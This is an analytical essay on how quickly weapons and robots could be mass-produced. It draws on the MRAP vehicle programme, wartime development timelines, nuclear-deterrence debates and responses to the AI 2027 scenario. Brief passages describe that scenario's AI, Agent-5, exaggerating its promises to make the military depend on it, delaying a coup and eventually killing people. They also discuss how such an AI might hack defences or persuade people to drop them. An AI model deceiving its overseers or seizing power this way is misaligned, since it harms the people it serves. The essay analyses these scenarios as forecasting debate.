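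The design was old, and other armies already used such vehicles. In 2002 an American military study compared seven models. The auditors concluded that the Defense Department knew about the threat and the remedy before the insurgency in Iraq began in 2003.

On 17 February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq sent an urgent request for 1,169 MRAPs. The Marine Corps' buyers had already seen a draft in November, asked companies in December what they could supply, and found nine possible makers.

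In June the head of the Marine Corps decided to replace every Humvee in Iraq with a better-armoured model already in production. The staff handling the MRAP request treated this as meeting the need and stopped work on the request in August, without asking the council that approves purchases for a decision. An information technology specialist closed the file in November 2006. The head of the Marine Corps later told the auditors that he had not meant to stop the request. The general who had signed it said he had expected vehicles within two to five years, although he had given it top priority and described the need as immediate.

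Meanwhile, insurgents responded to the armoured Humvees by placing more bombs under the road, where the vehicles were weakest. Marine commanders asked for 185 MRAPs in May 2006 and another 1,000 in July, this time through a process that served all the armed services. The first contract followed in November, 21 months after the original request but only six months after the May one.

### From contract to mass fielding

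Most of the later dates come from *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan 2009), GAO testimony to Congress. The number shipped to the war zones comes from the Inspector General.

| Lag | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to decision | Urgent request (February 2005) | First contract (November 2006) | 21 months |
| Decision to first delivery | First contract | First 10 vehicles (February 2007) | 3 months |
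| Decision to first capability | First contract | First units equipped and ready (October 2007) | 11 months |
| Decision to mass production | First contract | More than 1,000 vehicles made in a month (December 2007) | 13 months |
| Decision to mass fielding | First contract | 12,073 vehicles shipped to the war zones (November 2008) | 24 months |

The process took about 33 months from the request to the first capability, a quarter of the usual time. Waiting for a decision took about two-thirds of those 33 months.

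Robert Gates, the Defense Secretary, made the MRAP the Pentagon's top priority on 2 May 2007. The first capability came five months later, and mass production seven months later. The programme was already producing vehicles, but Gates multiplied its size. Congress provided $5.4 billion in the 2007 fiscal year and $16.8 billion in 2008, compared with less than $0.2 billion in all earlier years combined.

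| Month | Vehicles made that month | Total made |
|---|---|---|
| February 2007 | 10 | 10 |
| May 2007 | 60 | 137 |
| August 2007 | 168 | 517 |
| November 2007 | 840 | 2,118 |
| February 2008 | 1,425 | 5,658 |
| May 2008 | 1,079 | 9,049 |
| August 2008 | 1,103 | 12,028 |
| November 2008 | 609 | 14,186 |

Between May and December 2007, monthly MRAP output rose about twentyfold, doubling roughly every seven weeks. The *AI 2027* scenario would require a slightly faster rate, one doubling every six weeks, to go from 100,000 robots a month to a million, but the MRAP makers started from only 60 vehicles a month. Their output then levelled off at a little over 1,000 a month because the Pentagon had planned for about that many. A shortage of parts at two makers cut deliveries in January 2008, but they caught up within two months.

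Finished MRAPs took time to reach the troops. The number shipped to the war zones by November 2008 matches the number made by the end of August, which suggests a gap of about three months. In July 2009, makers had built 16,204 vehicles, and units in Iraq and Afghanistan had 13,848 of them. Most forecasts of robot armies end at production, so they leave out this delay.

By then Congress had provided about $22.7 billion for procurement, or roughly $1.4 million per vehicle.

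### How the Pentagon saved time

Buying existing vehicles saved the most time. Officials set a few minimum requirements, mainly for protecting the crew, and invited companies to offer designs they had already developed. Sullivan considers this the biggest difference between the MRAP and other purchases.

The Pentagon also used several makers at once, because none could build enough alone. GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) describes contracts with nine companies, each for up to 4,100 vehicles a year. The government promised to buy only four from each and based later orders partly on test results. One company failed to deliver its test vehicles in time, and another's did not meet the minimum requirements. Five makers received nearly all the orders, and four of them, like Ford at Willow Run, already had long experience of building vehicles in large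 numbers. Navistar, a maker of commercial trucks, received orders for the most vehicles, 5,214.

Testing ran alongside production. Engineers began blast and driving tests on the first vehicles in March 2007. Troops began trials in realistic conditions around October, when companies had made more than 1,000 vehicles, and finished in June 2008, when companies had made nearly 10,000. The Pentagon normally finishes such tests before it sends any vehicles to units.

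Planners also expected shortages of steel and tyres to limit output, so the Pentagon paid suppliers to add capacity and let makers buy armour plate from more countries. Gates gave the programme a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders before those without the rating. Some makers bought steel and parts at their own risk before they had orders, and some opened new plants.

The MRAPs came without radios, navigation equipment or bomb jammers. Each service used different equipment, so the government installed it in Charleston, South Carolina, instead of asking every maker to install it. There were 27 main layouts, and workers had to check that the devices did not interfere with one another. In one maker's vehicles, they had to take out the radio rack, turn it 90 degrees and put it back.

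Records from Charleston show that vehicles spent much of their time there waiting. The first ten waited two weeks for work to begin, and the work took another two weeks. A year later, workers processed 276 vehicles in one week. Each spent a little under ten days at the site, but installation took less than two days. Some of the remaining time went on preparation, but much of it was probably queueing, because makers had tended to deliver their vehicles all together at the end of the month. The program office reduced the queues by asking for weekly deliveries.

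The fivefold speed-up in *AI 2027* is possible only if at least 80% of the usual time is delay that good management can remove. At Charleston, about 80% of the time still went to something other than installation after a year of improvement. This is some of the best evidence for the scenario's claim, but it comes from a single step that people did by hand in rented floor space. Installing radios did not require new machine tools or a new steel mill.

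The Pentagon flew many of the early MRAPs to Iraq and switched to ships as the numbers grew. Airlift is expensive for a truck of 14 tons or more but would suit small drones much better.

### What the speed cost

Because the Pentagon tested the vehicles during production, it found problems after it had paid for them. Nearly all met the requirement for protection against bombs, but every maker's vehicles had shortcomings in reliability, handling or safety. GAO warned that design changes might mean refitting thousands of vehicles already delivered. The government also bought more than 100 vehicles from two makers but never sent them to units, because early tests revealed too many faults.

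Buying from five makers also left the armed forces with vehicles that had few parts in common. Mechanics had to learn several designs, so the program office set up a central school for them. The original contracts provided one company technician for every ten vehicles. At that ratio, a fleet of 15,838 would have needed nearly 1,600 technicians, and the Pentagon began handing the work to military mechanics instead.

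An army of 300,000 robots would need 30,000 technicians at the same ratio. Robots might eventually repair one another, but they would also need that skill before the army could fight for long. GAO notes that developing and buying a weapon usually accounts for only about 28% of its lifetime cost, and most of the rest goes to operation and upkeep.

Officials were also less careful about prices. Military Periscope's *Audit Discovers Flaws In Marine MRAP Purchase* (2009) reports that the Inspector General criticised how the Marine Corps set prices in the original contracts. Such lapses are easy to excuse when the vehicles save lives, and a government in an arms race would probably accept similar ones.

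### A lighter version for Afghanistan

The first MRAPs weighed between 14 and 24 tons, which was acceptable on Iraq's paved roads but too heavy for many roads in Afghanistan. In the summer of 2008 the Pentagon began looking for a lighter vehicle, the MRAP All-Terrain Vehicle or M-ATV, which weighs about 12 tons. Oshkosh, a truck maker, won the contract at the end of June 2009, and the first vehicles reached Afghanistan that October.

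The first vehicles again arrived about three months after the contract. About a year passed between deciding to look for a vehicle and signing the contract, roughly half the original wait. The second urgent purchase started from a much better position because the Pentagon had a programme office, test ranges with recent experience and money already flowing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* (2011) reports 6,980 M-ATVs in Afghanistan by July 2011, two years after the contract. The Pentagon had approved 25,700 MRAPs of all kinds, including 8,100 M-ATVs, and Congress had provided $38.3 billion.

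Insurgents adapted again by building larger bombs, and casualties among M-ATV crews rose. The Pentagon ordered 5,100 sets of extra armour for $245 million, but the added weight undid some of the reason for buying the vehicles. Many of the older MRAPs in Afghanistan stood unused because they were too heavy for the roads, and the Congressional Research Service asks whether the Pentagon had sent some of them mainly as a symbol. A buildout can deliver thousands of machines on schedule that turn out to be the wrong ones, and faster production does not prevent this unless managers also know what the enemy will do next.

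### Other urgent requests

The MRAP was the largest of many urgent purchases. The Inspector General's timeline includes several others that the Marine Corps made for Iraq, and together they show how long an existing product took to arrive once somebody had agreed to buy it:

| Equipment | Decision or funding | First use or delivery | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armour kits for Humvees | October 2004 | January 2005 | 3 months |
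| Factory-armoured Humvees | June 2005 | September 2005 | 3 months |
| MRAP-type vehicles for bomb disposal (122) | April 2005 | August 2005 | 4 months |
| Radio jammers | December 2005 | May 2006 | 5 months |
| MRAP-type vehicles for engineers (27) | April 2004 | October 2004 | 6 months |

The range is narrow, three to six months, and both MRAP contracts fall within it. The time before the decision varied far more. Marines asked for the 27 engineer vehicles in December 2003 and had the first one ten months later, while the request for 1,169 similar vehicles sat for 21 months. The Marine Corps could pay for the engineer vehicles without giving up anything large because the order was small. The auditors found that officials considering the larger request worried about cost, reliability and whether heavy trucks suited a force that has to move quickly.

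Equipment that did not yet exist took longer. The Marine Corps wanted camera towers to watch for people planting bombs, but engineers had to develop them first, so troops did not use them until February 2007.

To move faster, the Pentagon set up a special office in 2004 for needs that required an answer within 120 days. The Marine Corps had its own process for urgent requests. *Government Audit*, a post by the watchdog group POGO, reports that the Navy's auditors concluded in September 2007 that this process "was not effective". The auditors could not measure how well it worked. A Department of Defense audit describes marines deployed to Iraq in 2006 who went without laser dazzlers, which warn off drivers without killing them, although commanders had urgently requested them. One unit eventually bought 28 lasers of an unapproved type and never used them in Iraq. The Marine Corps later put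 its requests on a website where commanders could follow them.

Wider reform has been slower. In 2006 an expert panel recommended that weapons programmes reach their first capability within six years, but the average programme now takes about twice that long. In 2009 the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers, proposed a separate agency for urgent purchases that would accept a "75 percent solution".

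### Replicator and Drone Dominance

The Pentagon has since tried to buy drones in a similar way. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Defense Secretary, announced Replicator, a programme meant to field several thousand cheap autonomous machines within 18 to 24 months. When the deadline passed in August 2025, the press reported deliveries in the hundreds. By comparison, the MRAP makers built about 10,000 armoured trucks in the 20 months after their first contract.

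Money explains some of the difference. Replicator had roughly $500 million a year, about a thirtieth of what Congress gave the MRAP in 2008. It also included software that companies were still developing to coordinate drones from different makers. No American troops were dying for want of the drones, so nobody had Gates's reason for putting one programme ahead of everything else.

Drone Dominance followed in late 2025 with the simpler aim of buying small one-way attack drones, a kind that Ukrainian firms already make by the million. Like the MRAP programme, it tests several makers' products against one another and orders in rounds. The announced plan was to spend about $1 billion on more than 300,000 drones over roughly two years. The first round was for 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each, and by the last round a smaller group of makers would supply 150,000 at about $2,300 each.

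Ukrainian firms could make the 30,000 drones in about four days at their 2025 rate, for less than a tenth of the price. American makers can't use many of the cheap Chinese parts that Ukrainian workshops started with, because the law bars them from military drones. The first American orders therefore partly serve to create suppliers, which the MRAP programme hardly needed to do.

### How much applies to robots

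The MRAP programme gives the scenarios some support. Their special economic zones, unlimited money and impatient presidents are an exaggerated version of what Gates did in 2007, when production rose twentyfold in seven months under human managers. An AI that could draft contracts, chase suppliers and persuade officials might remove much of the 21-month wait, and might also have spotted the queue in Charleston on the first day.

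The three months between contract and first vehicle look harder to shorten. In every urgent purchase above, delivery took at least that long, even though a company already knew how to make the product. The ten MRAPs that arrived in February 2007, for example, came from a working production line. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, only three months pass between the first robot designs and a small robot army.

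The priority rating would also help robot makers much less than it helped MRAP makers, who used it to get steel ahead of other customers. Such a rating works when a programme needs a small share of an industry's output. Building a million humanoids a month would use up the world's 2025 output of planetary reducers in about two weeks. Robot makers would then need new gear factories, because priority over other customers could not get them enough reducers. Sullivan similarly points out that only one ordinary weapons programme at a time can be the highest priority.

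At its peak, the MRAP programme produced between 20,000 and 34,000 tons of vehicles a month. A million humanoids a month, at 80 kilograms each, would weigh about 88,000 tons, roughly three to four times as much. That is surprisingly close, and it suggests that the United States could supply the metal and the floor space. It offers little evidence that the country could make enough joints, because a million humanoids is 700 times the number of vehicles built in the MRAP's best month, and each has dozens of precise joints, while an MRAP is mostly welded plate on parts from the truck industry.

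The largest difference is the maturity of the product. The Pentagon now has a faster route for new weapons, which programmes are supposed to complete within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with several immature technologies. Of the eight such programmes still on it, seven have technologies that need further development. If superhuman AI arrives when capable robots are already on sale, the MRAP is a fair guide to the first year or two, with a first delivery in about three months and thousands of machines in the field within two years. If the AI has to invent the robots first, that timeline starts only when the design is finished.

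## New kinds of weapons and the time they take

The companies that built the MRAP started with trucks that other armies already drove, but many weapons in the scenarios do not exist yet. Engineers would have to invent them, then build and test prototypes, before factories could make thousands.

### The weapons in the scenarios

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 warns American commanders about Chinese drones, robots, interceptors, hypersonic missiles (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound) and an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. For the American side, Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest a few thousand undersea drones that would follow an enemy's missile submarines, ready to attack them all at once. They also suggest small attack drones that would need no radio signal and that a handful of spies could smuggle close to data centres and bases. By 2029 in *AI 2027*, both countries also have insect-sized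 drones that poison soldiers, bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones, new interceptors, and long-range missiles that are harder to intercept.

These weapons differ in how much invention they need. The attack drone would be much like the ones Ukrainian workshops already make, but with better software. The missiles and interceptors would improve on types that the great powers have built for decades. Nobody has fielded an insect-sized weapon, or an undersea drone that can trail a submarine across an ocean for weeks.

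The story's timetable is vague. Agent-5 promises weapons that can resist "whatever China can produce within a few months". The "few months" could be how long Agent-5 needs to deliver the weapons or how many months of Chinese production the weapons could resist. The new arsenals appear in the part of the story set in 2029, six to eighteen months after the promise. Agent-5 also has a reason to exaggerate, because it wants the armed forces to depend on it.

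### From a design to a weapon that works

Development has five steps, and AI would help with each of them to a different degree:

| Step | What AI could do by calculation | What still has to happen in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Compare far more options and foresee more faults | Somebody measures whatever nobody has measured before |
| Prototype | Plan the work and order the parts | Workshops make the parts and fit them together |
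| Physical test | Simulate routine trials and pick the most informative real ones | The missile flies or the drone dives |
| Correction | Trace a failure to its cause within hours | Workers change the prototype and test it again |
| Qualification | Plan the trials and analyse the results | Ordinary units use production models often enough to show that they are reliable |

Engineers repeat the middle three steps until the weapon works, so the total is roughly

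time = design + cycles × (build + test + correct) + qualification

Suppose a programme needs 18 months of design and 12 of qualification. In between come six cycles, each with four months to build a prototype, one to test it and three to correct the design. The programme then takes 78 months, or six and a half years. Each row below keeps the changes in the rows above it:

| Change to the invented programme | Total time |
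|---|---|
| None | 78 months |
| AI makes design and correction instant | 42 months |
| Better simulation cuts six cycles to three | 27 months |
| Workshops build each prototype in half the time | 21 months |
| Qualification runs alongside production, as it did for the MRAP | 9 months |
| The first prototype works | 3 months |

Even if all the thinking were instant, developing a new kind of weapon would take more than half as long as it otherwise would. To finish in a few months, the first prototype would also have to be right, and the armed forces would have to accept the weapon before they had finished testing it.

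The more a superintelligence could trust its simulations, the more cycles it could skip. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, and it relies on computer models and laboratory experiments to judge whether its warheads still work. The models are good because they draw on more than a thousand earlier test explosions, a record that doesn't exist for a new kind of weapon.

Enemies keep some of the missing data secret. To follow a submarine, a drone has to recognise how that submarine sounds in that particular sea, and the navy that owns the submarine works hard to hide this. The navy can also add noise or decoys once it suspects that somebody is following it.

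### How long past programmes took

| Programme | Decision | First successful test | First use or deployment | What held it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity fuze | August 1940 | January 1942 | January 1943 (29 months) | Parts that could survive being fired from a gun |
| Atomic bomb | October 1941 | July 1945 | August 1945 (46 months) | Producing the nuclear material |
| American long-range missile interceptors | December 2002 | September 2006, for the version deployed | July 2004 (19 months) | Faults that appeared only in flight |
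| US Army hypersonic missile, Dark Eagle | August 2019 | June 2024 | Planned for 2023, but missed | Failed and cancelled launches |
| US Air Force collaborative combat aircraft | April 2024 | August 2025 (first flight) | Planned before 2030 | Software and trials with pilots |

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, had the best physicists available and almost unlimited money. By the end of 1945 it had cost $1.9 billion. About 4% of that went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and more than 80% went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the nuclear material. The project saved time by building plants for several production methods at once, before anyone knew which would work best.

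Even so, the laboratory had to abandon one of its two main designs in July 1944. Physicists had suspected a problem with the plutonium that reactors would make, but could not confirm it until a reactor had produced a sample to measure. Hanford's first large reactor took about a year to build, and its plutonium reached Los Alamos only in early 1945. A superintelligence might have chosen the right design sooner, but it would still have had to wait for the reactor.

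The uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had never been tested at full scale, because its designers were confident in their calculations and component tests. It is the best precedent for a first prototype that works, although the Army still had to wait for enough uranium.

The proximity fuze was a small radio device that set off a shell when it came near its target, so gunners no longer had to hit an aircraft directly or guess when the shell would reach it. Engineers found out which parts were tough enough by firing them from guns and digging them up. Production was quick after that, and manufacturers made about 22 million fuzes by the end of the war, while the price fell from $732 to $18. Commanders did not allow the fuze to be used over enemy territory until December 1944, nearly two years after its first success at sea, because they feared Germany would copy it. An AI that sped up the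 engineering would not necessarily have changed that decision.

The United States deployed the interceptors first and tested them later. President George W. Bush ordered a defence against long-range missiles in December 2002, and the first interceptor was in its silo in Alaska 19 months later. The deployed version did not destroy a target in a test until September 2006. An improved version failed both of its tests in 2010 and did not succeed until June 2014. That correction took about four years, partly because engineers could fly so few tests. Much faster diagnosis and more missiles to test would both have helped.

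Hypersonic missiles have had similar trouble. The Army wanted its first battery in the field by 2023, but a test failed in 2022 and crews called off others before launch in 2023. The missile first flew successfully from its own launcher in December 2024, more than five years after the main contracts. The Air Force's version failed three tests in a row in 2021.

Early work on the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly beside piloted fighters, went much faster. General Atomics flew its aircraft 16 months after the Air Force picked two makers in April 2024, and Anduril flew its own about two months later. Both companies had started from earlier designs. The Air Force still allowed several more years for the jets to enter service, because it had to work out how they should fight.

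Large undersea drones have taken longer to develop than the jets. Boeing won the contract for the US Navy's Orca in February 2019 and delivered the first one, a test vehicle, almost five years later. Anduril's Ghost Shark, built for Australia, took less time, going from an agreement in 2022 to a first prototype in about two years. Neither had to keep up with a nuclear submarine that is trying to get away, as the drones in *AI 2027* do.

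The two wartime inventions took 29 and 46 months from decision to first use, compared with about 12 years for the average American weapons programme that GAO now audits. The new arsenals in *AI 2027* arrive six to eighteen months after Agent-5's promise, roughly two to eight times as fast as the wartime programmes. That pace is believable for attack drones, because engineers would mostly be improving the software of an existing machine. To match it with submarine-hunting drones, superintelligent engineers would have to do far better than the highest-priority teams in history, on a problem where the enemy controls much of the data.

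### Could new weapons defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after being attacked. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) notes that during the Cold War, either superpower could expect the other to destroy it in return for an attack. A weapon that took away an enemy's ability to strike back would therefore matter more than any number of robot soldiers, and a small number of them might be enough.

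Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND raised this possibility in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. The testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, is based on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. The first problem is that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". His example is a cyber-attack so thorough that the victim cannot respond with one of its own. Such a weapon would need no factory, so it could arrive much sooner than anything in the table above. But it would not affect the victim's nuclear missiles unless it could also reach the systems that launch them.

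A commentary from the institute LawAI explains why that is difficult. Nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them can work with 1950s technology, which leaves hackers little to attack. Many American warheads are on submarines spread across the ocean and hidden hundreds of feet underwater.

Writers who think AI could overcome this expect it to take years. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), describes a disarming strike as nearly impossible today because the attacker doesn't know where all the launchers and submarines are, and its missiles are not fast and precise enough to destroy silos before the other side fires. The paper expects that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s. That is about five years after the new arsenals appear in *AI 2027*, and close to 2034, when the LessWrong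 scenario has a working missile defence.

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blogger named pimpale argues that the main technologies needed for such a strike are already known: satellites that watch the ground constantly, interceptors in orbit and better guidance. Armed forces lack them because they cost too much or take too long to deploy at the necessary scale. AI would automate most of the engineering and cut the cost of each unit by orders of magnitude. If pimpale is right, the wait until a first strike is possible is mostly the time needed to build and deploy rockets and satellites, which a forecaster could estimate in the same way as the time needed to build and deploy robots. The post considers only whether such a strike is technically possible, not the politics.

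Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed whether AI will end nuclear deterrence, first in *Foreign Affairs* and then in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. They agree that a state able to escape retaliation would have an unmatched ability to threaten and coerce its rivals, but they argue that AI won't end deterrence. 80,000 Hours published the interview as *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), adding "(probably)" to the title.

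Some arithmetic supports them. Russia has about a dozen missile submarines. If an attacker could destroy each one with a given probability, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survived would be:

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance that at least one of 12 survives |
|---|---|
| 95% | 46% |
| 99% | 11% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

A single surviving submarine could destroy many cities, so a cautious leader would want something like the last row. To be 95% confident that a weapon works 99.9% of the time, engineers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. No navy could run 3,000 trials against another country's submarines, and practice against its own submarines would not show how the other country's behave. Simulations would have to supply the missing evidence, and a president would have to risk the country on them. The attacker would also need to deal with silos,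 bombers and lorries carrying missiles within the same few minutes.

The calculation assumes that success against each submarine is independent of success against the others. If one method of tracking worked against all of them, the odds would be better than the table shows. But one unexpected countermeasure could also defeat the whole attack, and testing would have to rule that out too.

A weapon can raise the risk of conflict before it works. Mitre warns that rivals' beliefs about a first-mover advantage could matter as much as the real advantage, and might lead them to strike early. He also points out that, in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first.

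### Buterin's reply and the forecasters' answer

*AI 2027* ends with an AI killing people, so it also has to explain why nobody could defend against it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that it does not, because the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Yet in the same story, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin writes that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

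Buterin's main example is the engineered disease that kills most people in the race ending. Better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Buterin puts the total at 10 to 20 and says it would stop every known airborne disease, even measles. A person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so his claim holds near the top of his range but not at the bottom, where each case would still cause more than one other.

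Buterin argues that these defences need only make an attack likely to partly fail, because an AI that already holds a strong position would then have a lot to lose by attacking. He doesn't expect them to win a war against a superintelligence. *AI 2027* already includes some of this reasoning about deterrence, since human nuclear weapons are one reason Agent-5 delays its coup.

The defences work only if three conditions hold: local authorities run physical security independently of the leading AI, that AI cannot hack all the defences at once, and it cannot persuade people that they don't need defences. Buterin is most optimistic about preventing hacking, because developers with equally good tools could find the bugs before releasing the software. Kokotajlo and Lifland partly agree. In a note to the slowdown ending, they expect cyber-defenders to have the advantage eventually, as AI improves.

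Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that a friendly AI and its company could prepare a defence against any particular attack quickly enough, but he doubts that the leading AI would have such a rival. He expects the leading companies to have bought, joined or crushed the others by 2028, and he thinks a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose anyway. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the lead, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. He also argues that a country could survive the first attack and still lose the war. France, for example, might protect its power grid from hackers and still face an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. He concedes that real events would probably be messier than the story.

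Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's estimate of robot doubling, replied in the same discussion that a six-month gap seems fine if physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. The dispute about defence is therefore about how long the buildout takes. If factories take three years to reach scale, a rival six months behind has most of that time to respond, but if they take six months, the leader may have finished before the rival starts.

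The number of units also matters. An attacker might need only a few thousand undersea drones, while Buterin's defences would go into hundreds of millions of buildings. If the lag is short for small batches but long for mass production, the attacker would have the advantage. Submarines are the exception, because the defender already has them at sea and the attacker has to invent something new.

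## The objection that physical work cannot be hurried

Kokotajlo and Buterin disagreed largely about whether factories and defences take months or years to build. Sceptics have a general argument for expecting years:

1. Making and improving machines requires steps that run at the speed of the world. Concrete has to cure, parts have to cross oceans, gears have to wear out in tests, and some faults appear only after customers have used a machine for a while.
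2. More intelligence shortens these steps only a little.
3. The slowest such step therefore sets the buildout lag, however clever the AI is.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion needs correcting, because a slow step adds to the lag only if other work has to wait for it. Builders can pour a foundation while a ship brings the machine tools, for example. The lag depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, and a good manager can shorten that chain by rearranging the work.

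### From a working robot to a billion

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has put numbers on the objection. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, he and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, discuss when AI could maintain and expand itself without any human labour. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. He expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a human body and 100 million to a billion cheap, durable robots.

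Lee points to robots that already worked but spread slowly. Six years before the conversation, he saw Starship's pavement delivery robots and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are not everywhere. Waymo had working self-driving taxis when he and Cotra spoke, but he expected Waymo to need years to replace most human drivers because it had to build factories and get regulators' approval.

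These cases are better evidence of slow commercial growth than of a physical speed limit. Lee says he can't tell exactly why Starship didn't grow faster, but suggests a mix of engineering for reliability, the cost of maintenance workers and thin profit margins, the last of which would not hold back a government preparing for war.

Cotra replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. She thinks poor software is the main reason these robots do little useful work, as it once was for self-driving cars. If good enough software arrived within ten years, it could run on all the robots built by then, and the question would be how many robots were needed. Once everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year, she would extrapolate the trend, as forecasters do with solar panels and batteries.

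Her example is 1,000 robots this year, 2,000 next year and 4,000 the year after. At that rate, makers would have built 100 million after about 17 years and a billion after 20, which is inside Lee's range. Beating his forecast takes a higher starting point or faster doubling:

| Trend in humanoid output | 100 million built | A billion built |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in the first year, doubling yearly | 17 years | 20 years |
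| 16,000 in the first year (as in 2025), doubling yearly | 13 years | 16 years |
| 16,000 in the first year, doubling every six months | 7 years | 9 years |
| Denain and Rivière's 5–10 million a year after three years, then doubling yearly | 6–7 years | 9–10 years |

Lee's forecast is therefore slower than the supply study's by a factor of about two, and it starts later because it requires a prototype as capable as a person.

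He also doubts that AI would know how to run the factories. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because so much of the know-how is unwritten. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on that work, because automating it is profitable. She adds that a more intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She expects general-purpose robots to handle mining and maintenance as well, much as AI systems learned coding, conversation and essay writing together from broad training.

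Robots might not be the only route. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves, and finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee agrees that a clever enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades.

Lee and Cotra agree that people could do much of the work robots can't yet do. Lee thinks an AI could run a society of workers wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could do everything. He thinks this would take tens of millions of workers, because someone has to be at each mine and telephone pole to do the 1% of the job that a robot can't. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands would be enough. A robot army requires far less than full self-sufficiency, and the first factories in *AI 2027* have human staff, so Lee's 50-year median is for a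 much later milestone than the one in the scenario.

Lee also concedes that robots need not match the human body. Cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. For most jobs today, he says, a simpler robot does 90% of the work more cheaply, and a person carries the parts to it. Relying on such robots makes an economy without people less likely but high output easier to reach.

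### A motor that fails after a week

Some steps are slow mainly because nobody pays to hurry them, and a buyer with enough money can shorten them without being especially clever. Engineers usually rate concrete by its strength after 28 days, but makers of precast beams use heat to harden them enough to move within a day. A container ship takes two or three weeks to cross the Pacific, while a cargo plane takes less than a day.

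Durability is harder to hurry. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has ground down. Suppose engineers run robots until that motor fails, redesign it and start again, and they want one that lasts 64 weeks. Even if redesigning and rebuilding took no time, the tests would:

| How the engineers proceed | Length of each test, in weeks | Total |
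|---|---|---|
| Each redesign doubles the motor's life | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 127 weeks |
| Each redesign quadruples it | 1, 4, 16, 64 | 85 weeks |
| The first redesign is good enough | 1, 64 | 65 weeks |
| Each redesign doubles it, and tests run eight times as fast | One-eighth of the first row | 16 weeks |

A superhuman designer who got the motor right on the first attempt would save only about half the time, because the final test has to run for as long as the motor is required to last. This is good support for the sceptics' premises.

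Faster tests help more than better designs. A ball bearing's expected life falls with the cube of the load, so doubling the load makes it wear out eight times as fast, and engineers can test a five-year bearing in seven and a half months. They can't raise the load very far, because a heavy enough load breaks parts in ways that ordinary use never would.

Testing more robots at once helps find random faults, but not faults that appear only after long use. A thousand robots running for a month accumulate 83 robot-years, enough to reveal a random fault that occurs once in ten robot-years. But none of them has run for more than a month, so a motor that wears out in its sixth month would pass the test.

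Makers could ship robots before they finish testing them, as the Pentagon did with MRAPs, even if the robots needed a new elbow every few months. An army could tolerate such robots for a while, and durability matters little for an attack drone that flies only once. Short lifetimes would be a much bigger problem in an industrial explosion. If robots lasted six months, factories would have to replace the whole stock twice a year before they could add to it.

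### Where intelligence stops being the limit

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts much of the sceptics' argument but still expects very fast progress. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks it would neither transform the world within days nor add very little.

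Amodei proposes that people think about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that could similarly run short when intelligence is plentiful:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
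- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Predictability.** In a chaotic system, even enormous computing power lets people see only slightly further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow the use of things that already work.
- **Physical laws.** Computation, for example, needs a minimum amount of energy.

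For biology, he guesses that powerful AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. He is very sceptical of 100 years in one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce. Even a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the work that nobody can hurry takes up no more than a tenth of the usual time.

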